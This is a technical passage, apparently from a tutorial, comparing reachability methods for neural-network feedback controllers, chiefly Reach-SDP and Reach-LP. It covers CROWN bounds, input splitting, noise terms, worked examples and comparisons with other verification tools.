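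Part of the contraction-guided method's speed would not carry over to Reach-SDP. The method uses interval bounds rather than semidefinite programs, and its subcells take little computation because they reuse a larger cell's network bounds. The closest equivalent in Reach-SDP would be to keep the larger cell's multipliers for the neurons and solve only for the others. This is sound, since multipliers with the permitted signs are valid everywhere, but the smaller cell's bound can end up no tighter than the larger cell's. In the one-neuron loop, keeping λ = 1/2 from the program for [−1, 3] gives the same bound, −7/8, for the cell [−1, 1], and the exact bound needs a larger λ.

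Two other results do carry over from a cell to its pieces. Neurons that never switch in the cell don't switch in the pieces, and the cell's reachable sets remain valid for each piece, so the software can intersect the new sets with the old ones. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) makes similar use of earlier results in a verifier that searches through cases. Once the solver rules out a combination of neuron states for a region, that combination stays ruled out in all its subregions.

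### Which variables to cut

Cutting all n variables at once produces 2ⁿ pieces, while cutting one at a time produces two per cut. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists several ways to choose the cuts. One uses the network's gradients to decide which cells to cut. Another chooses the variable using shadow prices, which measure how much a bound would change if a constraint moved slightly.

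The first layer's weights give a simple rule for choosing which variable to split in Reach-SDP. If variable k has width d_k in a cell, it contributes |W_ik| d_k to the input range of neuron i. Summing these contributions over the neurons that switch in the cell shows which variable causes most of the switching. The rule ignores deeper layers and the plant, so it is worth checking by running the two or three most promising cuts for one time step.

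Reach-SDP accepts any polytope as an initial set, so the cuts don't have to be parallel to the axes. Cutting along the surface where a first-layer neuron's input is zero makes that neuron always active in one piece and always inactive in the other. Doing this for every neuron would produce far too many pieces, but it can be worthwhile for the one or two neurons that cause most of the gap.

### When to stop

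For verification, a cell needs no more cuts once its sets satisfy the specification, however loose they are. If a simulated trajectory from a cell violates the specification, further cuts can't help, because the trajectory is a counterexample. The rest of the budget should go to the remaining cells, starting with those whose sets exceed a limit by the most.

Some cells will fail no matter how small they are. In the published version of the cart example, one corner of the initial set leads exactly to the 5-metre limit, so the cell at that corner always fails with padded bounds. The procedure therefore needs a minimum cell size, and the engineer should look at the cells that reach it. If they cluster around one corner, the specification probably has no margin there.

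### When splitting is the wrong remedy

The number of uncertain variables matters more than the number of state variables. If the quadrotor's starting velocities are known almost exactly, it may be enough to halve the range of each of the three position variables, which gives 8 cells instead of 64. If 12 variables are all uncertain and all influence the neurons, even one cut per variable requires 4,096 runs. An unknown constant such as the mass adds another variable to cut. Splitting the initial set can't handle a disturbance that changes at every step, because the set doesn't contain it.

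Splitting is a slow way to reduce the excess that comes from the shape of the bounding sets. For the rotating square, getting within 10 percent of the true half-width after ten steps takes 310 pieces per side, or 96,100 cells. Adding four diagonal facets makes the bound exact without any splitting. It is therefore worth computing, before splitting, how much of the excess is inherited, how much comes from the relaxation and how much comes from the shape.

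## Compare with linear programming: Reach-LP

Splitting the initial set multiplies the number of runs, so it works best with a method that runs very quickly. Everett, Habibi and How (2021) introduced such a method, Reach-LP, in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Reach-LP handles the same loops as Reach-SDP and returns the same kind of sets, but solves linear programs instead of semidefinite ones. In a longer journal article later that year, Everett and colleagues replaced many of the linear programs with a formula.

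### Two affine functions around the controller

Reach-LP builds on CROWN, a 2018 method by Zhang, Weng and colleagues for bounding networks in isolation. For all states x in a given box, CROWN encloses the controller π between two affine functions:

K_lo x + k_lo ≤ π(x) ≤ K_up x + k_up

To see where they come from, take one ReLU with output y whose input v ranges from v_min < 0 to v_max > 0. The graph of a ReLU bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

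y ≤ v_max (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

The ReLU also lies above every line y = sv with a slope s between 0 and 1, and CROWN uses one of these lines as the lower bound. It usually takes s = 1 if the input range extends at least as far above zero as below it, and s = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the upper and lower bounds. If the input range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is linear on it and needs no approximation.

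For a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the output. To bound a control input from above, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the control input as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. The result is an affine function of that layer's inputs, and so of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat step 2 with these until only x remains.

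For a lower bound, CROWN swaps the two lines in step 2. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, and CROWN finds these ranges with the same procedure, one layer at a time. According to Everett and colleagues, the amount of computation grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons.

### From the controller to the next state

Reach-LP now needs an upper bound on aᵀx⁺ for each facet direction a. The plant equation gives

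aᵀx⁺ = aᵀA x + aᵀB u + aᵀc

The row aᵀB has one entry per control input. If an entry is positive, a larger input pushes the next state further in the direction a, so the worst case is CROWN's upper bound on that input. If the entry is negative, the worst case is the lower bound. Let K_a and k_a collect the rows chosen in this way. Then

aᵀx⁺ ≤ (aᵀA + aᵀB K_a) x + aᵀ(B k_a + c)

The right-hand side is an affine function of the current state, mᵀx + n. Maximizing it over the current polytope is a linear program with one variable per state variable. The program has no variables for the neurons because CROWN has already eliminated them.

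If the current set is a box with centre q and half-widths rᵢ, no solver is necessary. Each state variable independently takes the end of its interval that makes mᵀx larger, so the maximum is

mᵀq + n + Σᵢ |mᵢ| rᵢ

For an ellipsoid with semi-axes rᵢ along the coordinate directions, the sum becomes √(Σᵢ mᵢ²rᵢ²). The rest of the method is the same step-by-step recursion as in Reach-SDP, with the same proof that the sets contain all reachable states.

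Take the loop from the introduction, x⁺ = x + u with x in [−1, 1] and u = −y₁/2 + y₂/2, where y₁ = max(x, 0) and y₂ = max(−x, 0). For an upper bound on u, CROWN uses y₁ ≥ x and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, which give

u ≤ 1/4 − 3x/4

Adding the plant's x gives x⁺ ≤ 1/4 + x/4 ≤ 1/2, the exact bound.

Reach-LP runs CROWN once per time step and uses the result for every facet, so extra facets take little time. Reach-SDP chooses all the multipliers again for each facet. With several control inputs, Reach-LP's bounds can be looser because it bounds each input separately. If two inputs both equal the output of the same neuron and the facet depends only on their difference, the neuron's output should cancel, but the separate bounds allow one input to be high while the other is low. Starting CROWN's backward pass from the combination aᵀB π(x) would keep the cancellation but require one pass per facet.

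### The one-neuron loop again

For x⁺ = 3x/4 − ReLU(x) and the starting set [−1, 3], CROWN's two lines are

x ≤ y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4

The lower line gives x⁺ ≤ 3x/4 − x = −x/4, which is at most 1/4. The upper line gives x⁺ ≥ 3x/4 − 3(x + 1)/4 = −3/4. Repeating the step gives:

| Step | True set | Reach-LP | Reach-SDP with facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−3/4, 0] | [−3/4, 1/4] | [−7/8, 0] |
| 2 | [−9/16, 0] | [−9/16, 3/16] | [−21/32, 0] |
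| 3 | [−27/64, 0] | [−27/64, 9/64] | [−63/128, 0] |

Reach-LP is exact at the lower end and Reach-SDP at the upper end, so neither method dominates the other.

Reach-LP's upper bound is loose because CROWN fixes the slope s before the plant and the facet are taken into account. With s = 3/4 instead of 1, the bound would be x⁺ ≤ 3x/4 − 3x/4 = 0, which is exact. Reach-SDP finds this slope automatically. The multipliers in its certificate, −x⁺ = (3/4)(y − x) + (1/4)y, combine y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 into y ≥ 3x/4. Some later tools tune the slopes by optimization.

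For the lower bound, Reach-SDP lacks the line above the ReLU. The mixture that limited this bound to −7/8 has an average x of 1/2 and an average y of 5/4, but the line would require y ≤ 9/8 at that x. The published constraints hold for inputs of any size, so they can't include a line that depends on the input's range. However, Hu and colleagues mention that interval arithmetic or linear programming can refine the constraints for a particular region.

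This suggests combining the two methods by running CROWN first and then adding the upper line of each switching neuron to the semidefinite program, with its own nonnegative multiplier. In the example, a multiplier of 1 on this line proves x⁺ ≥ −3/4, so both ends become exact. The combined program is never looser than Reach-LP when both start from the same box, because Reach-LP's bound is a weighted sum of the neurons' lines and the box's inequalities, and the semidefinite program can reproduce every term. The addition needs at most one multiplier per neuron, far fewer than the multipliers for pairs.

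An even simpler option is to run both methods and keep the smaller offset for each facet. This also gives the exact set here, though it can't combine constraints from both methods in one proof.

### One experiment, two sets of numbers

Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator, using a network with two hidden layers of five neurons and a horizon of five steps. They ran each method once on the whole initial set and once with that set split into 16 cells. The journal article repeats the experiment, reports different results, and adds two methods that first bound the network's output and then apply every possible output at every state. The error is again the excess area relative to a box around simulated states.

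| Method | Conference paper: time, error | Journal article: time, error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s, 206 | 42.57 s, 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347.14 s, 19.35 | 670.26 s, 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s, 848 | 0.017 s, 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 9.87 s, 19.87 | 0.263 s, 34 |
| CROWN, plant analysed separately | not tested | 0.023 s, 654,556 |
| simulation-guided intervals, plant analysed separately | not tested | 0.888 s, 70,218 |

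Analysing the network and plant together rather than separately makes the largest difference to the error. Reach-LP and the separate version of CROWN use the same bounds on the network and take about the same time, but the separate version's error is 412 times as large.

The ratios that the authors give in their text and captions don't always match these numbers. Recomputing them from the table gives:

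| Comparison | Conference paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP against Reach-SDP, neither split | 32 times as fast, 4.1 times the error | 2,500 times as fast, 7.7 times the error |
| split Reach-LP against unsplit Reach-SDP | 2.1 times as fast, about 1/10 of the error | 162 times as fast, about 1/6 of the error |
| both split | 35 times as fast, 1.03 times the error | 2,550 times as fast, 2.8 times the error |

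The text of the conference paper correctly states that split Reach-LP reduces the error tenfold in half the time, but a caption swaps the two factors. A caption in the journal article gives the speedup of unsplit Reach-LP as 4,000, but the table gives about 2,500. Everett's tutorial reports a 4,000-fold speedup and a sevenfold reduction in error for split Reach-LP, but the correct factors are 162 and 6. The abstract of the journal article slightly understates these factors as 150 and 5.

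The speedup of unsplit Reach-LP over Reach-SDP grew from 32 to 2,500 between the two papers for three reasons. The closed-form solution for boxes accounts for a factor of 13, since Everett and colleagues report 0.229 seconds for the same calculation with a linear-programming solver. That solver-based version was itself 2.8 times as fast as in the conference paper. Reach-SDP also took 2.1 times as long as before, although it ran on what should be a faster processor. The closed-form solution works only for boxes, so the speedup for other polytopes is about 190 at most.

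The errors also changed, and a different treatment of the actuator limits may have contributed. The closed form can't be the reason, because it returns the same bounds as the solver. The conference version caps the chosen bound on the controller at the limit it might exceed, and stops with an error if the bound violates the opposite limit. This keeps the problem a linear program. The journal version appends Reach-SDP's two clipping layers and relaxes them with a lower slope of zero. This handles every case, because the bounds stay within the limits. But if the network's output might exceed the upper limit anywhere in the box, the upper bound on the control input becomes that limit for every state in the box. The conference version's bound is at least as tight whenever it applies. The change in how the limits are treated wouldn't explain why split Reach-SDP's error fell from 19.35 to 12.

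Comparing areas also makes the differences look larger than comparing widths does. An error of 34 means the computed set is about 5.9 times as wide as the sampled box in each direction, and an error of 12 means 3.6 times. For the unsplit methods in the journal article, the computed sets are 14 times as wide for Reach-SDP and 40 times for Reach-LP.

In the conference paper, the cart had to end in a goal box that extends 0.25 from the origin in both variables and to stay out of an avoid set. All the methods except unsplit Reach-LP proved this. Reach-SDP's error of 206 was therefore small enough for the proof, and reducing it tenfold did not change the result. Splitting changed Reach-LP's result from "unsure" to "yes", and split Reach-LP took half the time that Reach-SDP needed.

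### Deeper networks

Everett and colleagues also trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons for the same plant. Reach-LP took between 0.6 and 0.74 seconds on each. Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds with ten layers, and splitting the initial set into 16 cells would raise this to more than three and a half hours.

The Reach-LP paper describes Reach-SDP's runtime as appearing to grow exponentially with depth. Polynomial growth is enough to explain its measurements, and the theory of semidefinite programming contradicts exponential growth. For a fixed accuracy, the number of interior-point iterations grows at most with about the square root of the matrix size, and the work per iteration is polynomial in the numbers of rows and unknowns. If the program includes multipliers for all pairs of ReLUs, going from two layers to ten increases the total number of ReLU multipliers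 from 102 to 1,482. A dense solver's work per iteration can then grow by a factor of about 3,000. The measured time grew by a factor of about 40, from 20 seconds to just over 800, probably because fixed overheads dominate the small programs.

From ten layers to 40, a dense solver's work per iteration would grow polynomially, by a factor of roughly 3,000, while the exponential trend would predict a factor of almost a million. Dropping the pair constraints could also reduce the work. The ten-layer program would then have only 156 multipliers for its ReLUs, although its bounds may be much looser.

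The experiment measured only runtimes, so we don't know whether Reach-LP's sets were still useful with ten layers. Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on networks without a feedback loop give reason to doubt it, because the linear-programming bounds became much looser than the semidefinite ones as depth increased. They used a different linear relaxation, but CROWN also approximates each neuron separately with lines, and its errors accumulate from layer to layer.

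### More state variables

Reach-LP's closed form scales well with the number of state variables. Everett and colleagues trained a controller for a model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three control inputs, and used the closed form to compute bounds on all 270 variables in about 25 seconds. Reach-SDP would need 540 programs for each time step, one for each side of the box, and each program's matrix would have more than 270 rows.

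They plot the sets for only two of the variables and give no error for this model, so the result shows that the calculation is fast, but not that the sets are tight enough to verify anything.

For the quadrotor, which has six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, computing 12 sets took 4.89 seconds in the conference paper and 0.11 seconds with the closed form. Dividing the initial set into 16 cells raised the closed-form time to 1.7 seconds. At these speeds, an onboard computer could update the bounds during flight as new state estimates arrive. Without splitting, one analysis takes about as long as the quadrotor's 0.1-second time step, so it would have to start from the state expected when the calculation finishes.

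For plants with polynomial terms, Everett and colleagues also use semidefinite programming. They keep CROWN's bounds on the network, replace products of state variables with new variables, and bound the resulting quadratic problem with a semidefinite relaxation. They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force includes a cubic term, for six steps of 0.3 seconds. The computed sets contained all sampled states but were looser than those for linear plants.

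### Noise

Reach-LP includes noise from the start. The controller receives a measurement x + e instead of the true state x, and a disturbance w acts on the plant. CROWN must then cover all possible measurements, so its input box grows by the measurement error. If each eⱼ lies within ±ēⱼ and each wᵢ within ±w̄ᵢ, the bound on aᵀx⁺ also rises by

Σⱼ |(aᵀB K_a)ⱼ| ēⱼ + Σᵢ |aᵢ| w̄ᵢ

In the loop from the introduction, a measurement error of up to 0.1 raises the upper bound from 0.5 to 0.6. The true maximum with this error is 0.55.

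The printed formula for w mistakenly chooses between the upper and lower limits of w by the signs of aᵀB, which has one entry per control input, while w has one entry per state variable. It should use the signs of a. For the double integrator and a = (1, −1), aᵀB is the single number −0.5. Software that applies its sign to both entries of w would choose both lower limits. With limits of ±0.1, it would add 0 to the bound instead of 0.2, and the resulting set could exclude reachable states.

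Everett and colleagues tested the method on the quadrotor with sensor noise of ±0.001 and process noise of ±0.005 in every variable, and the boxes still gave meaningful bounds over 12 steps. But they discretized the quadrotor with Euler's method, which at full tilt causes a position error of about 1.8 centimetres per step, more than three times what the process noise could cover. The sets therefore apply to the Euler model, not to the original differential equation.

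The Reach-LP paper presents its guarantee under noise as an advantage over Reach-SDP. The advantage holds only over the published version, because adding a few terms to the semidefinite program extends Reach-SDP to bounded noise, as shown earlier.

### How fair is the comparison?

The main numbers come from one plant with two state variables and a network of ten neurons. Splitting works better with few state variables, so this example favours the faster method, Reach-LP. In the time that one unsplit Reach-SDP run takes in the journal article, Reach-LP could analyse about 2,600 cells. That allows about 50 pieces per variable with two variables, fewer than four with six, and fewer than two with 12.

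The comparison also depends on the facet directions. It measures the areas of rectangles, and boxes cause wrapping that no relaxation of the network can prevent. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that better directions would improve both methods, and that they tested Reach-SDP only with polytopes although it can also compute ellipsoids. Hu and colleagues used eight facets on the same plant with a slightly larger network, and the sets in their plots fit tightly over six steps. This suggests that much of Reach-SDP's error of about 200 comes from the boxes. If so, the comparison understates how much tighter Reach-SDP's treatment of the network is. Both methods could be tested with better shapes by using the adapted directions of Entesari and Fazlyab.

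The runtimes probably depend heavily on software. Everett and colleagues implemented Reach-SDP in Python with the solver MOSEK and CVXPY, a general modelling layer that translates an optimization problem into the form a solver requires. With four facets per step, the 42.57 seconds in the journal article are about two seconds per semidefinite program, which is very long for a matrix with 15 rows.

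A test by Entesari and colleagues supports this suspicion. They ran Reach-SDP for five steps on the same plant with a larger network, with hidden layers of ten and five neurons, and it took 2.01 seconds in total. That was only 2.3 times as long as Reach-LP with greedy splitting, which took 0.89 seconds. They don't specify which implementation of Reach-SDP they used, though one of them, Fazlyab, also co-wrote the Reach-SDP paper. Still, a difference in processors can't plausibly explain why a larger problem took a twentieth of the time. Compared with 2.01 seconds, the closed form's 0.017 seconds would be a speedup of roughly 100 instead of 2,500.

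The modelling layer slows down linear programs too. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) studies the reverse problem of finding which states lead to a given target set, for the same plant and controller. Two changes, "DPP" and "SkipLP", cut its basic algorithm's runtime from 1.54 to 0.86 seconds. DPP is a CVXPY feature that lets the software translate a problem once and reuse it with new numbers. A fair comparison would apply similar speedups to both Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, and would also remove the neurons that never switch before building the semidefinite programs.

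With the same 16 cells, split Reach-SDP has the smallest error in both papers, although its lead in the conference paper is only 3 percent. With the same computation time, Reach-LP would probably have a smaller error on this plant, because it could analyse about 40,000 cells in the 670 seconds that split Reach-SDP took, or 200 pieces per variable instead of four. Finer grids tightened Reach-LP's sets considerably in Harapanahalli and colleagues' test. Even if Reach-SDP were implemented to run much faster, Reach-LP could still analyse many more cells in the same time.

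### Which method to use

Reach-LP is the better method to try first in almost every case. It often takes less than a second, and if its sets satisfy the specification, the proof is as good as one from tighter sets. The proof is also easier to check. The closed form computes every bound with additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons, so interval arithmetic can account for all rounding errors without testing eigenvalues.

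If Reach-LP answers "unsure", the next choice depends mainly on how many variables are uncertain:

- With up to about three uncertain variables, split the initial set and keep using Reach-LP. Thousands of cells take less than a minute for a small network.
- With six or more uncertain variables and a network of at most a few dozen neurons, use Reach-SDP with CROWN's upper lines added. Splitting produces too many cells here, so a tight bound on each cell is worth its computation time.
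- With hundreds of state variables or a deep network, only Reach-LP is practical with a general-purpose solver. If few of the variables are uncertain at the start, splitting those can still help.
- If the excess comes from the shape of the sets, add facets before changing methods. Extra facets are much faster to compute in Reach-LP, even though sets that aren't boxes require the linear-programming solver.

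The two methods can also work together on a single problem. Reach-LP can run on all the cells first, and Reach-SDP can then run only on those that fail. Reach-SDP's programs can start from Reach-LP's neuron ranges, and at each step the software can keep the tighter of the two bounds in each direction.

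## When the program is still too loose or too slow

Even Reach-LP and Reach-SDP together can return "unsure", and a large controller can make the semidefinite programs too slow to finish. The engineer can then improve the programs or switch to another tool. For a small network, improving the programs is worth trying first, because the published version ignores the range of each neuron and includes a multiplier for every pair of neurons, even when the multiplier isn't needed.

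### Add the neurons' ranges

The basic ReLU constraints hold for inputs of any size, so they don't include constraints that hold only on the range of inputs a neuron actually receives. CROWN's upper line gives one such constraint for each switching neuron. In the one-neuron loop, it is y ≤ (3/4)(x + 1), and adding it makes the bound exact.

Khalife and colleagues describe ranges by products instead of lines. If a neuron's input v lies between l and u, they add (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0, and they add the matching product for its output. In the first hidden layer, the product for the input often contributes nothing. Suppose the starting set is the box |xᵢ| ≤ 1 and v = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Interval arithmetic gives |v| ≤ s, where s = Σ |wᵢ|. But

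s² − v² = s Σ |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ²) + [s Σ |wᵢ|xᵢ² − (Σ wᵢxᵢ)²]

and the bracket is nonnegative for every x by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The program can therefore derive this range from the box's own constraints. It can't derive the line in the one-neuron loop, so the lines are useful even in the first layer.

In deeper layers, the gain depends on how tight the ranges are. Interval arithmetic ignores how neurons move together, so Khalife and colleagues tighten the ranges one layer at a time:

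1. Enclose the layer's outputs in a polytope, using one semidefinite program per facet. There are at least two facets per neuron, and extra ones can follow the directions to which the next layer responds most strongly.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of each of the next layer's inputs over this polytope by linear programming.
3. Intersect these ranges with those from interval arithmetic, remove the neurons that never switch, and go on to the next layer.

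Khalife and colleagues also strengthen the pair constraints. For each pair of neurons, the basic version uses only the sum of two products of nonnegative quantities, one from each neuron. They use all four such products and give each its own multiplier. This would take 9,660 multipliers for 70 ReLUs, so they form the products only within groups of at most ten neurons, which takes 1,260 multipliers for seven groups. They also add a positive semidefinite matrix for each group, but the engineer can leave these matrices out because they contribute only squares and can't tighten the bound.

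They tested these improvements on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers and five outputs. The comparison included NNV, a toolbox that represents sets as affine images of polytopes; CORA, a general reachability toolbox; and α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimizes its slopes. Khalife and colleagues report the solver time per bound. The table shows that time multiplied by ten, because each network needs ten bounds.

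| Method | Average width of the first output's range | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| semidefinite program, single-neuron constraints and interval ranges | 182 | 83 s |
| the same with groups of ten | 128 | 2,390 s |
| the same with groups of ten and tightened ranges | 93 | 2,580 s, plus the time to tighten the ranges |
| NNV | 332 | 5.9 s |
| α-CROWN | 373 | 3.1 s |
| CORA | 5,242 | 0.16 s |

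The simplest semidefinite program already gives bounds half as wide as α-CROWN's. The groups reduce the width by another 30 percent but take 29 times as long, so they should be tried last. The tightened ranges can also improve α-CROWN itself, whose output ranges shrank by about a third when Khalife and colleagues passed them to it.

These results are for networks without a plant. In a feedback loop, the bounds must be computed again at every step, so bounding six state variables by boxes over ten steps takes 120 programs, two per variable at each step. For a network of this size, solving them would take about 17 minutes with the simplest constraints and eight hours with the groups.

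The case for semidefinite programming is weaker for tanh networks. The fitted constraints of Khalife and colleagues gave narrower output ranges than NNV and CORA on all 27 sizes of random network. Compared with those ranges, α-CROWN's were 7.9 percent narrower on average with 16 neurons per layer, but up to 26.6 percent wider with 64. On a trained controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, with 27 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, the semidefinite bounds were only 1.2 percent tighter than α-CROWN's and took 28.5 seconds instead of 3.6.

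### Let the solver choose the direction

To check an obstacle, Reach-SDP normally computes all the facets of the next set and then tests whether the two sets overlap. One program can replace both steps. Suppose the obstacle consists of all x with gᵢᵀx ≤ hᵢ for every i. The program looks for nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1, and for the largest γ such that every next state satisfies

Σ λᵢ(gᵢᵀx⁺ − hᵢ) ≥ γ

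If γ is positive, no next state is inside the obstacle, because every term of the sum is zero or negative at points inside it. The weights enter the matrix inequality linearly, as a facet's offset does, so the solver can choose them along with the multipliers. In effect, it chooses the facet direction that best separates the reachable set from the obstacle.

Khalife and colleagues use the same technique to prove that at least one of several conditions on a network's outputs holds. The technique fails if some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, because no single plane then separates the sets. Splitting the initial set can solve this.

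The program only checks obstacle avoidance. It doesn't produce the complete set that the recursion needs to start its next step, so the saving is greatest at the last step or in a joint program that starts from the initial set.

### Add pair constraints only when they matter

For the quadrotor controller with 70 ReLUs, dropping all pair constraints reduces the neurons' multipliers from 2,625 to 210. A dense linear system of the smaller size takes about 2,000 times less work to solve, although other parts of the solver then account for most of the work. Keeping only the pairs from neighbouring layers leaves 1,339 multipliers.

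Most pairs are redundant, and the solver's own output can identify the useful ones afterwards:

1. Solve the program without pair constraints.
2. Take the worst mixture from the dual solution. Solvers return it as a matrix of averages of products of the entries of ξ.
3. Compute the average of every pair constraint over this mixture.
4. If no average is negative, stop.
5. Otherwise add the constraints with the most negative averages and solve again.

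If the procedure stops at step 4, the mixture satisfies every pair constraint on average, so the full program could not give a tighter bound. Stopping earlier still gives a valid bound.

Suppose two neurons receive the same input x from [−1, 1], and the controller outputs y₁ − y₂. The true output is always 0, but without the pair constraint the best provable upper bound is 1/2. An equal mixture of two points attains this bound, one with x = y₁ = y₂ = 1 and the other with x = −1, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −1. Because the inputs are equal, the pair constraint reduces to −(y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0. The mixture violates it, since the left side averages −1/2. With the pair constraint, the solver can bring the bound as close to 0 as its precision allows.

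### Use the zeros in the matrix

Without pairs across layers, each neuron's constraints involve only its own layer and the one before. The matrix of a facet program is then mostly zeros away from its diagonal, except in the last row and column, which hold the constants. This pattern is called chordal. By a theorem from linear algebra, a matrix with this pattern has no positive eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices with no positive eigenvalues, one for each group of connected variables. The solver can therefore use the smaller matrices and get the same bound.

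Splitting the matrix into smaller groups is hardly worthwhile for one step of the quadrotor loop. The groups have 39, 65, 36 and 7 entries, so the largest is almost as big as the full matrix, which has 77 rows. Dividing the entries that neighbouring groups share also adds 1,132 unknowns.

A joint program gains much more. With ten steps, the full matrix has 707 rows and the largest group has only 71. Factoring all the small matrices takes about 80 times less work than factoring the large one. To obtain these groups, the engineer must keep each later state as a separate variable and add the plant equation as a constraint, because eliminating the later states links every step to all earlier ones. The overlaps between groups add about 900 unknowns per step, so the solver also has to exploit the sparsity of its linear equations.

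The groups also make it practical to multiply constraints on the starting set by constraints on the neurons. These products were enough to make the bound exact in the one-neuron loop. Sparse polynomial optimization keeps the program small by including only products of constraints within the same group. Newton and Papachristodoulou applied this method to neural feedback loops in 2022.

### Separate agents that interact weakly

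Some large loops consist of many small ones and can be split into smaller programs. For example, ten vehicles might drive in a line, each with a position, a velocity and one control input. Each vehicle's controller has 20 hidden neurons, which makes 22 ReLUs after clipping, and reads the vehicle's own state and that of the vehicle ahead. A facet program for the whole line has 241 rows and 24,750 multipliers for its ReLUs. But a vehicle's next state depends only on the current states of two vehicles and on one network, so a program for one vehicle needs 27 rows and 297 multipliers. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) studied decomposition for multi-agent systems with neural network controllers.

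Separate sets for the vehicles omit how their positions are related, so they bound the gap between two vehicles poorly. The engineer can bound the gap directly by adding a facet for the difference of the two positions. The program for this facet includes both vehicles' networks and has 51 rows, still far fewer than 241.

### Affine bounds with branching on a GPU

If these changes aren't enough, a different tool may suit the problem better. The comparisons below don't include Reach-SDP. They use different problems and computers, so only times from the same experiment are comparable.

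*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the verifier α,β-CROWN to control problems. The verifier treats the whole loop, including the plant, as a chain of simple operations and bounds the result above and below by affine functions. The plant can therefore contain products, fractions and sines. The α in the name refers to the adjustable slope of the linear lower bound on each ReLU.

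To check a property, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with one bound over the whole initial set. If both fail, it splits the set, discards the cells it can verify and splits the rest again. It cuts each cell along the variable with the largest |aᵢ|dᵢ, where aᵢ is the variable's coefficient in the affine bound and dᵢ is the cell's width along that variable. A GPU can process tens of thousands of cells at once. In six dimensions, a grid with six pieces per variable has 46,656 cells, far too many for Reach-SDP.

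The price is looser bounds on each cell, as the ACAS Xu results show. The input set must also be a box, which causes wrapping if the engineer computes a new box after every step. There are two simple ways around this:

- Write the state as x = q + Rz, with z in a box and R a fixed matrix, and make this the first operation in the chain. The set of states is then a tilted box.
- Chain all N steps together and test the specification directly on the final state, with no sets in between.

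### Exact sets with on-off variables

Mixed-integer programming describes a ReLU exactly. If its input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, an extra variable k that is either 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v − l(1 − k), y ≤ uk

For k = 1 these inequalities force y = v, and for k = 0 they force y = 0. A linear plant adds only linear equations, so each facet offset is exact for the loops that Reach-SDP handles, even when one program covers several steps. The program may take too long to solve, because the number of on-off combinations can double with every neuron that switches.

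Hybrid zonotopes store the reachable set itself in a similar form. A hybrid zonotope contains all points c + Gξ + Hβ, where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, each entry of β is either −1 or 1, and ξ and β satisfy given linear equations. This form can represent a union of many convex pieces, so the set doesn't have to be enclosed in a simpler shape and there is no wrapping. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for loops in which the plant and the controller are both recurrent networks, which remember earlier inputs. Each ReLU that switches adds four entries to ξ, one entry to β and three equations.

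In the example with two carts and four state variables, the number of switching ReLUs grew from three at step 2 to nine at step 5. Each switching ReLU needs an on-off variable, and nine such variables allow up to 512 pieces. If 14 of the quadrotor controller's 70 ReLUs switched at every step, ten steps would need 140 variables. Even testing whether the set touches an obstacle requires solving a mixed-integer program.

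Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of on-off variables. They rank the switching ReLUs by the area of the triangle between their upper and lower lines, which is −lu/2, and keep those with the largest triangles exact. They replace the others with their triangles, as in linear programming. With a limit of two instead of nine, the sets for the carts became larger but still contained the exact ones. Because the plant is modelled by a trained network, the result applies to the real carts only if someone also bounds the network's modelling error.

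### Nonlinear plants

Reach-SDP needs a linear plant, and treating a large linearization error as a disturbance can make its sets too loose to be useful. Polyhedral enclosures handle the nonlinear terms directly by breaking the plant into functions of one variable, bounding these with piecewise linear functions, and combining the bounds with the network in a mixed-integer program. CORA instead represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which are images of a box under a polynomial map and can be curved. Computing them requires no search over combinations.

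Akinwande and colleagues compared both approaches with OVERT's algorithm on problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The table gives the time and the volume of the final set:

| Problem | Polyhedral enclosures | OVERT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum, 2 states, 20 steps | 1.1 s, 0.053 | 0.7 s, 0.052 | 0.7 s, 1.8 |
| car following another, 6 states, 50 steps | 12 s, 0.0134 | 111 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,160 |
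| cart with an actuator (TORA), 4 states, 20 steps | 562 s, 0.67 | 984 s, 0.64 | not verified, 603 |

CORA verified the car problem even though it computed an enormous final set, because the specification constrains only some of the variables. It failed on the cart problem, where the specification constrains all four. Akinwande and colleagues chose the least precise CORA settings that could verify each property, so the volumes of its final sets don't show how tight its bounds can be.

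Many tools for nonlinear plants use Taylor models, which describe the state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines simple Taylor models with CROWN on a GPU. For a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, the method computed bounds for 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations.

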